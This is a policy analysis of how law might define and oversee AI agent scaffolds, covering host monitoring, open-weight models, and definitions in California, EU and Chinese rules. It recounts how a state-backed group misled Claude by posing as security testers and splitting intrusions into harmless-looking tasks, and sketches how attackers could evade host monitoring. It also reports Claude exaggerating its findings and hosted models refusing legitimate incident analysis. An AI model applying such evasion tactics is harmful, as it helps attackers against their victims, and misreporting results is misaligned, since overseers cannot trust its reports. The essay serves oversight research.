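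A narrower rule could count only the inference a developer runs to produce training data, including failed attempts, and add it up across successive rounds of the loop. This would exclude the customer-service company and the spam filter. But developers could describe their data generation as product testing or scaffold research and later decide to train on the results. To prevent this, the rule could also cover any stored trajectories that a developer later selects by success, whatever their original purpose. In registered data centres, inspectors could check developers' declarations against usage records. For bought, published or covertly collected trajectories, they would have to rely on tracing the data's origin and testing the finished model.

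## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, and what a host can see

Anthropic noticed the mass copying of Claude because outsiders can reach the model only by sending requests to servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. A company that runs a model for others is its host. If the law allowed people to use capable models only through hosts, the hosts might be able to watch for dangerous scaffolds. An espionage campaign in 2025 gives some idea of how well that would work.

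### A scaffold built on Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The company is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

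The group built its own scaffold on top of Claude Code, which supplied the basic agent loop. The group's software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, stored the results and started the next stage. The tools were mostly free programs that professional security testers use, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did not see the larger plan.

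Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in the summary, then corrected it a day later. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

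The group did not need to train a model, and it mostly wrote code to connect existing tools. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compare the group with other attackers in a sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. The group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute the score to the scaffold. But the score also depends on who the attacker is and how much harm results, so a state group with government victims would have scored highly even with much simpler software. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model working without the group's scaffold.

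### Ten days of investigation, and outside doubts

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and shared information with authorities. Afterwards it improved its automated classifiers and began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

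Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought the company had played down the human role, and some suspected marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts also questioned how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own systems.

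The 80% to 90% estimate is especially uncertain because Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and a host cannot see what people do away from its service. If the group's staff spent weeks studying targets or analysing stolen files without Claude, the true share would be lower. The exact figure matters less for oversight. Even if Claude did only half the work, Anthropic had enough evidence to find the operation and cut it off, though only after some intrusions had succeeded.

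### What reaches the host

Every turn of the agent loop passes through the model, so the model's host can see much of what an agent does, even when the scaffold runs on the customer's computer.

| Evidence | What the host can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | All text going into and out of its model | The purpose of a job that looks harmless by itself |
| Tool calls | Commands the model requests, and results the scaffold sends back | Anything the scaffold does without consulting the model |
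| Timing and volume | Request rates, working hours and parallel sessions | Work by people or by other companies' models |
| Accounts | Payment details, network addresses and links between accounts | Who is really using a stolen or borrowed account |

The scaffold's code stays on the customer's machine, but the host can sometimes work out what the code does. Anthropic published a diagram of the group's system, which it could probably reconstruct because so much of the work passed through Claude. If a scaffold sends only a tenth of its jobs to Claude, Anthropic sees only that tenth. A careful builder could plan an operation with an open-weight model on their own hardware and send a hosted model only the hardest steps, worded as ordinary programming questions.

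Because individual jobs can look innocent, the host has to connect them across sessions and accounts. Guru and colleagues are developing signals for this, such as long autonomous sequences, model-directed changes of plan, and tool use through MCP, but legitimate agents do all of this too. The request rate is also less distinctive than it was in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) notes that one ordinary coding agent can generate thousands of requests a day.

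In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download public programs, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the scaffold.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public code sites and agent leaderboards for new techniques and then retest their existing models. If a newly published scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, the host can tighten its safeguards the same day.

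### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can build a scaffold around the model and run it without going through a host, and the developer cannot withdraw it. AISI calls the release of open weights for highly cyber-capable models a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". People can also remove or bypass the safeguards in such a model without anyone noticing.

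Many users of open weights rent chips from cloud companies. These companies know who pays and how busy the chips are, but they don't normally inspect what customers compute. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring this content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by one day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier.

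The gap in hacking ability seems larger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open one. AISI's summer estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

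*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly during private tests. Raschka's comparison also leaves out stronger models that laboratories have not released.

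Even if open models trailed closed ones by a year, attackers would not need a host for long to use the 2025 campaign's method. By December 2026, the best open models were well past the level of the Claude models the group had used fifteen months earlier. Hardware is not much of a barrier for a well-funded group either. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 1,100 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. The model could therefore run, with little room for context, on a cluster small enough to avoid registration under the MIRI draft.

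AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A better scaffold around an open model could shorten that time.

### How fast OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw shows how quickly a scaffold can spread. It is a free AI agent that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can read email, manage files and run commands. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. By 2 March 2026, about 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, and users had made 47,700 copies to modify. It works with hosted models such as Claude, and Chinese developers adapted it to DeepSeek's open-weight models. That March, nearly a thousand people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it, according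 to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

Companies and governments tried to restrict the use of OpenClaw, mainly because an agent with access to someone's email and passwords can leak them. A Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for possible removal. Some of Bloomberg's sources said the ban also covered certain employees' personal phones when they used the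 company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

These measures limited where people could run OpenClaw but did not stop anyone from copying or improving it. At the same time, some Chinese local governments were offering support for businesses built on it. China issued wider rules on agents in July, and OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August.

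Anthropic had more direct control, but only over use of its own model. From 4 April, it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with outside agent software, starting with OpenClaw. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Anthropic said it could not sustain the demand. Axios reported that in May the company allowed outside agent software on subscriptions again, with a separate monthly credit.

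A host can therefore often recognise a popular scaffold and change the terms for using it. Anthropic could do nothing about the same software running on an open-weight model. OpenClaw is an ordinary assistant, and its spread does not show that it gives models dangerous abilities, but a scaffold that did give them such abilities could spread the same way.

### Customer checks and monitoring in the cloud

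Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of oversight that cloud companies could carry out, either as hosts of models or as owners of the chips that customers rent.

Customer checks would require a company to verify who its customers are, as banks do. This would make it harder to open thousands of false accounts, like those Anthropic says Chinese companies used to copy Claude, but it would not stop someone from using a real customer's account. In one case from the September 2026 report, attackers stole a company's access key for Claude and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A state could also set up a genuine business to pass the checks. Critics cited by Goemans and colleagues consider such checks incompatible with existing privacy rules.

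Content monitoring would mean checking prompts and outputs for dangerous work. To limit the intrusion, an automated system could scan the traffic and keep a log for inspection only when a very precise classifier found signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Contracts often promise customers confidentiality, and checking everything adds considerable cost.

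Content monitoring can also block defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, investigated a break-in by an AI agent. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI models undergoing a test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The security team asked hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyse the logs, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

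**Usage monitoring** would look for unusual amounts or patterns of computing without reading any content. It is the least intrusive option, and it suits misuse that needs a lot of inference, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. It will probably stand out less as more businesses run agents all day. Axios reported that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their 2026 AI budgets by May.

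Each method is weak alone because attackers are rare. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. A classifier that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Suppose also that usage spikes for 80% of attackers and 1% of innocent customers. If the two signals are independent and the host investigates only flagged customers whose usage spikes, it would investigate 72 attackers and about 10 innocent customers.

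Flags and usage spikes will not be independent, because security companies discuss attacks and also run large searches. If half of the wrongly flagged customers have usage spikes, the host would investigate 72 attackers and 500 innocent customers. Customer checks could then remove most of the 500, if the host has already verified that they do legitimate security work. Goemans and colleagues also think the methods are most promising when combined.

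Anthropic already does some of this by sending riskier security requests through a verification programme that lets approved defenders continue. That helps companies that enrol in advance, but a small company dealing with a sudden break-in may not have enrolled. Verification also shifts some of the risk to the approved accounts, which become more valuable to steal.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that these measures are premature or unworkable by saying they don't claim all of them are ready. They want research to begin now, because waiting until controls on models have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. This justifies trials but doesn't answer the privacy objection, which a regulator could better address with firm limits on what hosts may keep, for how long, and who may see it.

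### What mandatory hosting would achieve, and its price

A law that required models to be hosted would make the use of scaffolds partly visible, but it would reveal much less about how people build them. A builder could develop a scaffold on an open-weight model that is already public, then connect it to a stronger hosted one. The host would not see the scaffold until it was in use. An automated search for a better scaffold would be easier to notice if it ran entirely on the hosted model, because it needs so many runs.

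The benefit also depends on whether training continues. If developers kept training stronger models but stopped releasing weights, open models would fall further behind each year, and hosts would oversee a growing share of what AI can do. If a treaty stopped training, the gap would stay roughly the same. Hosted models would then be only about three to seven months ahead, based on the December 2026 figures, and scaffolds around the open models might close some of that gap.

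Customers would lose substantial privacy, because hosts can catch a divided attack only by linking a customer's sessions and sometimes reading them. Hospitals, law firms and critics of governments would have to accept this monitoring from a company that a government could compel to share its records. Today they can avoid it by running an open model themselves.

Competition would suffer as well. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it competes with many of the scaffolds it would oversee, and it has already changed the price of using a rival one. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, called the April decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and give up leadership in open models to other countries. But most of the large technology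 companies behind a letter against regulating open weights have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

Political support for a general requirement looks weak. American officials considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, but backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The government's voluntary security reviews reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

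How much independent researchers would lose depends on the kind of work they do. Most scaffold experiments need only a model's outputs, so they could continue on hosted models as long as the host allowed them and kept the same version available. Experiments that alternate between training and scaffold search need the weights. Security researchers would be at the greatest risk, because their ordinary work looks like an attack and a host could cut them off by mistake.

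A narrower rule would require hosting only for new models that exceed a set level of dangerous capability, much as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview. Smaller models would stay open for research, private use and competing products, and hosts could concentrate their monitoring on the most dangerous systems. Regulators would have to test each model inside the best available scaffolds before its developer released the weights, because they could not undo the release if someone later built a better scaffold.

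## Laws that tried to define the software around a model

A rule that licenses scaffolds, restricts their export or requires testing models inside the best available ones has to define a scaffold. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and China have all written definitions that relate to this software, mostly while trying to regulate something else.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. It applied to "covered models", meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions. It also applied to "covered model derivatives", which, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), include any copy of a covered model "combined with other software". A separate definition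 of "post-training modification" covers changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including by giving it "access to tools or data".

That wording plainly covers scaffolds, but the bill gave scaffold builders no duties. The duties fell on the "developer", the person who first trained the model or who fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The developer would have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and review its safeguards every year.

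A good argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows the model best and can test it before release, while a scaffold builder may be a student with no means of testing. But the developer would have to anticipate software that other people had not yet written. The bill softened this by excluding harm from a combination of model and software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause it. To apply that exclusion, a court would have to ask what the same software could have done with a weaker model. Nobody has yet run that comparison properly, even for vulnerability-finding.

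The bill also did not cover scaffolds around smaller models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the model the hypothetical laboratory uses, with about a twentieth of the compute needed to make it a covered model, so the bill would not have restricted what the laboratory built around it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group whose advice guided a successor, SB 53, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the derivatives. Instead, it counts compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

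The compute spent on a scaffold search probably would not count as a material modification. The two examples before the phrase both change weights, and courts usually read a general term in light of the examples next to it. The sentence is also about how to measure the compute a model "was trained using". Even if the search compute did count, the hypothetical laboratory's total would be 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 15% of the threshold.

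SB 53 keeps the phrase about other software but gives it a smaller role. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for combination with other software, and the definition of catastrophic risk has an exclusion much like the one in SB 1047. Neither provision imposes duties on outside builders.

SB 53 does more to regulate scaffolds that the model's own developer builds. A developer must publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in a published framework how they decide what counts as substantial. A company could choose a test based on capability, which a major new scaffold might meet, or one based on training, which a scaffold would never meet. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every three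 months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. That duty would cover a model working inside an unreleased scaffold.

The definitions may change soon. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update them.

### The European rules on models and systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from the product built on it. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and its provider has to document it and respect copyright. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An AI system is what people use, typically a model with at least an interface. Most duties for systems depend on their purpose.

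The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls these views preliminary, and MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that they prompted questions about whether every agent qualifies as an AI system.

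A company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model can therefore become the provider of a system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it also becomes the provider of a *model* only if it modifies the model in a way that leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

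The principle could cover a scaffold, since a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but the one-third rule can't, because it measures training compute and a scaffold uses none. A company could use a scaffold to double a model's success rate on a dangerous task and still score zero under the rule. A regulator could in theory apply the principle instead, because the guidelines call the rule indicative and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But this is unlikely, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

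The Commission's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is high even for changes to the weights. For gpt-oss-120b, it is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban further training of an existing model. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion at present.

### Counting the data behind a modification

The guidelines are stricter about data that a model generates for training. In assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, providers should generally include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". That covers the inference used to generate private training data, including samples the developer discards. This is close to the narrower rule for scaffold records suggested earlier, although it relies on the provider's own estimate, which may be off by up to 30%.

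Under this rule, the hypothetical laboratory is not a model provider if it stops after its 10^25 FLOP scaffold search, because it has trained nothing. Suppose it goes on to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b on the best records, using just under 10^22 FLOP. The compute that directly updates the weights is less than 1% of the one-third threshold. But the fuller count also includes the search and the original training, which brings the new model's total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

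It is unclear which count applies. The guidelines use the simple count for models without systemic risk, and the fuller count for models that have it or are being assessed for it. If the laboratory first asks whether it is a modifier, it can use the simple count and stop there. If it first asks whether the new model poses systemic risk, the fuller count applies, and the search alone is six times the one-third threshold.

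The laboratory could also bring its total back to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its records. The fuller count leaves out compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because nobody could reliably tell such data from the rest of the internet. Publishing the records would also let everyone else train the same abilities into their own models. Compute that helps only through what people learn from it is exempt too, so the search would add nothing to the count if an engineer merely studied it and then wrote a better training method.

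The Act addresses effects directly in one way, by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The Commission notes in its answer on agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It could therefore respond if someone published a scaffold that made a small model dangerous, but the new duties would fall on the model's provider, not the scaffold's publisher.

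### Current status of the European rules

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

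In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. None of the changes the firm lists affects the one-third rule.

Under transparency guidelines the Commission adopted the same month, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This could help people who receive an agent's emails, but it doesn't limit what a scaffold can add to a model. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the duty to notify doesn't apply to an agent that talks only to other machines.

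### China's definition of an agent

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued joint opinions on intelligent agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates their definition of agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition comes much closer to describing a scaffold than anything in the Californian or European texts. The model mostly supplies the decision-making, but the other abilities usually depend on the software around it.

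The strictness of the rules depends on where people use an agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and can require filing, testing and recalls. Uses in office work and entertainment are subject to self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms. The opinions also call for stronger security management of model access, programming interfaces and "extension tools", and for research into a platform for registering agents' identities and declaring their capabilities.

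Much of this is a plan for future rules. Officials are to "explore" the registration platform and "study" security tests, and a capability declaration might be useful to a regulator one day. The opinions also call for more research on tool use, long-term memory and cooperation between agents, the kind of work that a limit on scaffolds would restrict. For now, then, a Chinese company that built a much better scaffold for office work would be following government policy.

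### The Manus decision

China has been much firmer about who may own such software. Manus, an agent company founded by a Chinese team, moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced it would buy Manus at a valuation of more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. By August, Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

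Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the legal basis only as "in accordance with laws and regulations". The order named no statute and gave no reasons. Lawyers at O’Melveny infer that it rests on China's rules for security reviews of foreign investment, because the office that runs those reviews issued it. They also note that the order refers to the Manus "project", not to any legal entity, which suggests that moving the headquarters made no difference.

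Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at JunHe in Beijing, thinks the authorities were worried about losing data, skilled staff and strategically important technology, including the company's orchestration software, which divides work among several models (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Export law may also have mattered. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that core AI algorithms were already restricted technology under China's export catalogue, so transferring them abroad requires a licence. These are reasonable inferences, but the order confirms none of them.

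If Zhou is right about the technology, a government treated a scaffold as a strategic asset without having to define the term. It could do this because investment review covers "key technologies" in general and depends on who will control a business, with control defined broadly enough to include influence over its staff or technology. But without a definition, nobody can tell from the decision which other companies it would apply to.

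### Five objects under each definition

The differences are easier to see with concrete objects. Suppose that someone other than the model's developer makes each of these:

- a prompt, one page of instructions for checking whether an attacker could reach a suspected software flaw
- an agent loop, 100 lines of code that send text to a model, run the commands it requests and return the results
- a connector that lets a model search a company's database
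- a memory file, with notes on which approaches to a problem have failed
- a commercial orchestration service, which runs hundreds of agents for paying customers on models from several companies

The builder connects each one to a leading model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, without changing its weights. The table shows whether each definition covers the result.

| Object | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU rules for models | EU rules for systems | China's May opinions |
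|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Arguably | No | No | Only as part of a system | Only as part of an agent |
| Agent loop | Yes | No | No | Yes, if supplied with a model | Yes, once it runs a model |
| Database connector | Yes | No | No | Only as part of a system | As an extension tool |
| Memory file | Probably, as data | No | No | Only as part of a system | Only as part of an agent |
| Orchestration service | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

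SB 1047 covers the most cases. The prompt is the doubtful one, because a page of English is hard to call software, but it does change what the model can do, and the bill covered changes "by any means". The orchestration service is difficult for a different reason: it holds no copy of the model and only sends requests to a host. A court would have had to decide whether the host's copy was "combined" with software running on someone else's computers.

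SB 53 and the EU's rules for models don't cover any of the five objects, because both measure a modification by the compute used to make it, which in practice means training compute. The MIRI draft's definition of training doesn't cover them either, because it depends on changes to a model's parameters.

The EU's rules for systems and China's opinions cover finished products better than their parts. That is sensible for consumer protection, since a memory file can't mislead a customer by itself. It is less useful for controlling capabilities, because people publish, copy and improve the parts. Someone could assemble an agent from a loop, a connector and a file of notes downloaded from three authors, none of whom had supplied an agent.

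China's investment review would cover only the orchestration service, because it is the only one of the five with a company that could be bought.

### Definitions by form

SB 1047's phrase about other software defines that software by how it is built, so a lawyer can apply it by reading the code, without running it. China's list of five abilities is partly this kind of definition, since an inspector can check whether a program stores memories or executes commands.

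Such definitions cover ordinary software because scaffolds are ordinary software. An email program, spelling checker or hospital appointment system that uses a covered model is a copy of that model combined with other software. The 100-line loop, which could be used to book a restaurant or break into a bank, meets all five parts of the Chinese definition once it is running. It reads results, keeps a history, lets the model choose the next step, exchanges messages with the user and executes commands.

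Lawmakers could try to narrow the definition by adding a minimum number of agents, tool calls or lines of code. Builders could easily stay below any such number, for instance by splitting one program into several. A bigger problem is that small differences in form can have very large effects. In the *Blow Out* case, both scaffolds ran two searches and any lawyer would have put them in the same legal category, but the old one always failed and the revised one nearly always succeeded.

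Form can also mislead in the other direction. The ALFWorld scaffold contained all the relevant knowledge in its code and came with a tiny model, so a definition that starts from a large model would not cover it. Encryption software, whose export the United States controlled in the 1990s, is easier to define by form because it has a specific function that an expert can usually recognise in the code.

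### Definitions by effect

A definition by effect would depend on what the software adds, regardless of how it is built. It might cover any software that raises a permitted model's success rate on an agreed set of dangerous tasks by more than a stated amount. The Commission's principle of a "significant change" in capabilities is of this kind, and so is the MIRI draft's ban on activities that materially advance toward superintelligence.

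This approach exempts the email program and covers the dangerous scaffold, even if the scaffold is only a page of text. But no one can tell whether the rule applies until someone has built and tested the software, and by then the builder may have published it. Builders of ordinary products would also have to test for every kind of danger on the list or guess whether the rule applies.

Whether the rule applies can also change while the software stays the same. A loop that adds little to today's best open model might add a great deal to one released next month, which could bring its author under the rule. How much a loop adds also depends on the inference budget.

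When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it has to consider whether people can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does fairly well on all three criteria, since a developer plans a large run long before it starts. A definition of a scaffold based on its effects clearly fails on advance notice and does poorly on simplicity. Outsiders could verify that it applies only if they had the software, the model and the budget for a proper test.

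For modified models, the Commission states the rule in terms of effect and uses a measurable input as the indicator. For scaffolds, the obvious input is the inference compute spent on developing them. That indicator would cover the hypothetical laboratory's enormous search but miss the prompt, the loop and nearly every published scaffold search, including those by Yang and colleagues that cost $20 each.

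### Definitions by purpose

The EU's rules for high-risk systems and China's tiers avoid some of these problems because they depend on what people will use a system for. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from May 2026 adds that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.

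An orchestration company that advertises agents for any job could therefore have a high-risk system, and could change that by rewriting its terms of use. Regulating software by its stated purpose is a workable way to protect job applicants or patients, because a company that sells to hospitals has to say so. It doesn't work well for a general capability, because the same orchestration software may be high-risk in recruitment and almost unregulated in an office, and someone who wants to use it for an attack will not declare a sector.

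### Regulating the organisation

Another option, called entity-based regulation, is to regulate the organisations that make the software instead of defining the software. A law selects organisations by their size, spending or activities and gives them duties that cover all their relevant work, so nobody has to decide whether a particular scaffold is a regulated object. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, use their models internally with the same care, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

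This works well for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which both train leading models and build leading scaffolds. A regulator who examines either company can ask about the model and the scaffold together, so the company can't avoid questions about a capability by moving it from the weights into the software. Audits and interviews are also practical because there are few such companies. Outsiders can easily check a revenue threshold, and SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue so that a large group can't avoid the threshold by operating through a small subsidiary.

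SB 53 is weakest on small builders, because its heavier duties apply only to companies that have both $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An orchestration company that trains no models is exempt whatever its revenue, and a ten-person laboratory meets neither condition. In one of the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The finding does not mention companies that have no model of their own.

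A size threshold is reasonable for training because a leading model costs so much that only a large organisation can produce one. Building a scaffold doesn't require a large organisation. One programmer published the first version of OpenClaw, and Fort scanned the FreeBSD kernel for less than $100. Even the compiler project cost about 0.004% of the revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

Lawmakers could drop the training requirement and cover organisations according to how much inference they buy. This would add the larger orchestration companies and anyone running a search on the scale of the hypothetical laboratory's, and hosts already have the billing records to identify them. It would be the most useful extension of SB 53's approach, since those companies can afford to test what they build. It would still miss people who run open models on their own chips. A threshold low enough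 to include a single programmer with a good idea would also include a large part of the software industry, and lawmakers would again have to distinguish dangerous programs from ordinary ones.

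## United States export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to license software that was easy to copy and had mostly ordinary uses. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Officials also controlled programs that contained no encryption but had a place to plug it in. Those controls are the closest precedent for regulating software built to receive a model.

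### What a licence required

Cryptography had long been mainly a military and diplomatic tool, and the law still treated it that way when companies began putting it in ordinary software. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 National Research Council study of the policy, quotes the munitions list, which covered systems, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as well as technical information about cryptography.

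Every export of an item on the Munitions List needed approval from the State Department, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The department had no deadline, could refuse on the general ground of national interest, and could keep its reasons classified. No court could review the decision. The Commerce Department kept a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds. Much of the argument over encryption exports in the 1990s was about which list a product belonged on.

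Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. The government intended the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let it see what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run whatever they did.

What counted as an "export" was unclear once people could download software. In a 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept that someone could post encryption software on an American server if they changed the folder's name every few minutes and put a notice beside it that the software was only for the United States and Canada.

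### Key length as a threshold

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key. A k-bit key has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. In 1992, the government and the software industry agreed that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list.

To qualify, a program had to use one of two approved encryption methods and prevent users from changing the method. The State Department sent the company some sample data and a key, and the company returned the encrypted result. If the result matched the known answer, the program passed. Nobody has a test this objective and easy to run for measuring what a scaffold adds to a model.

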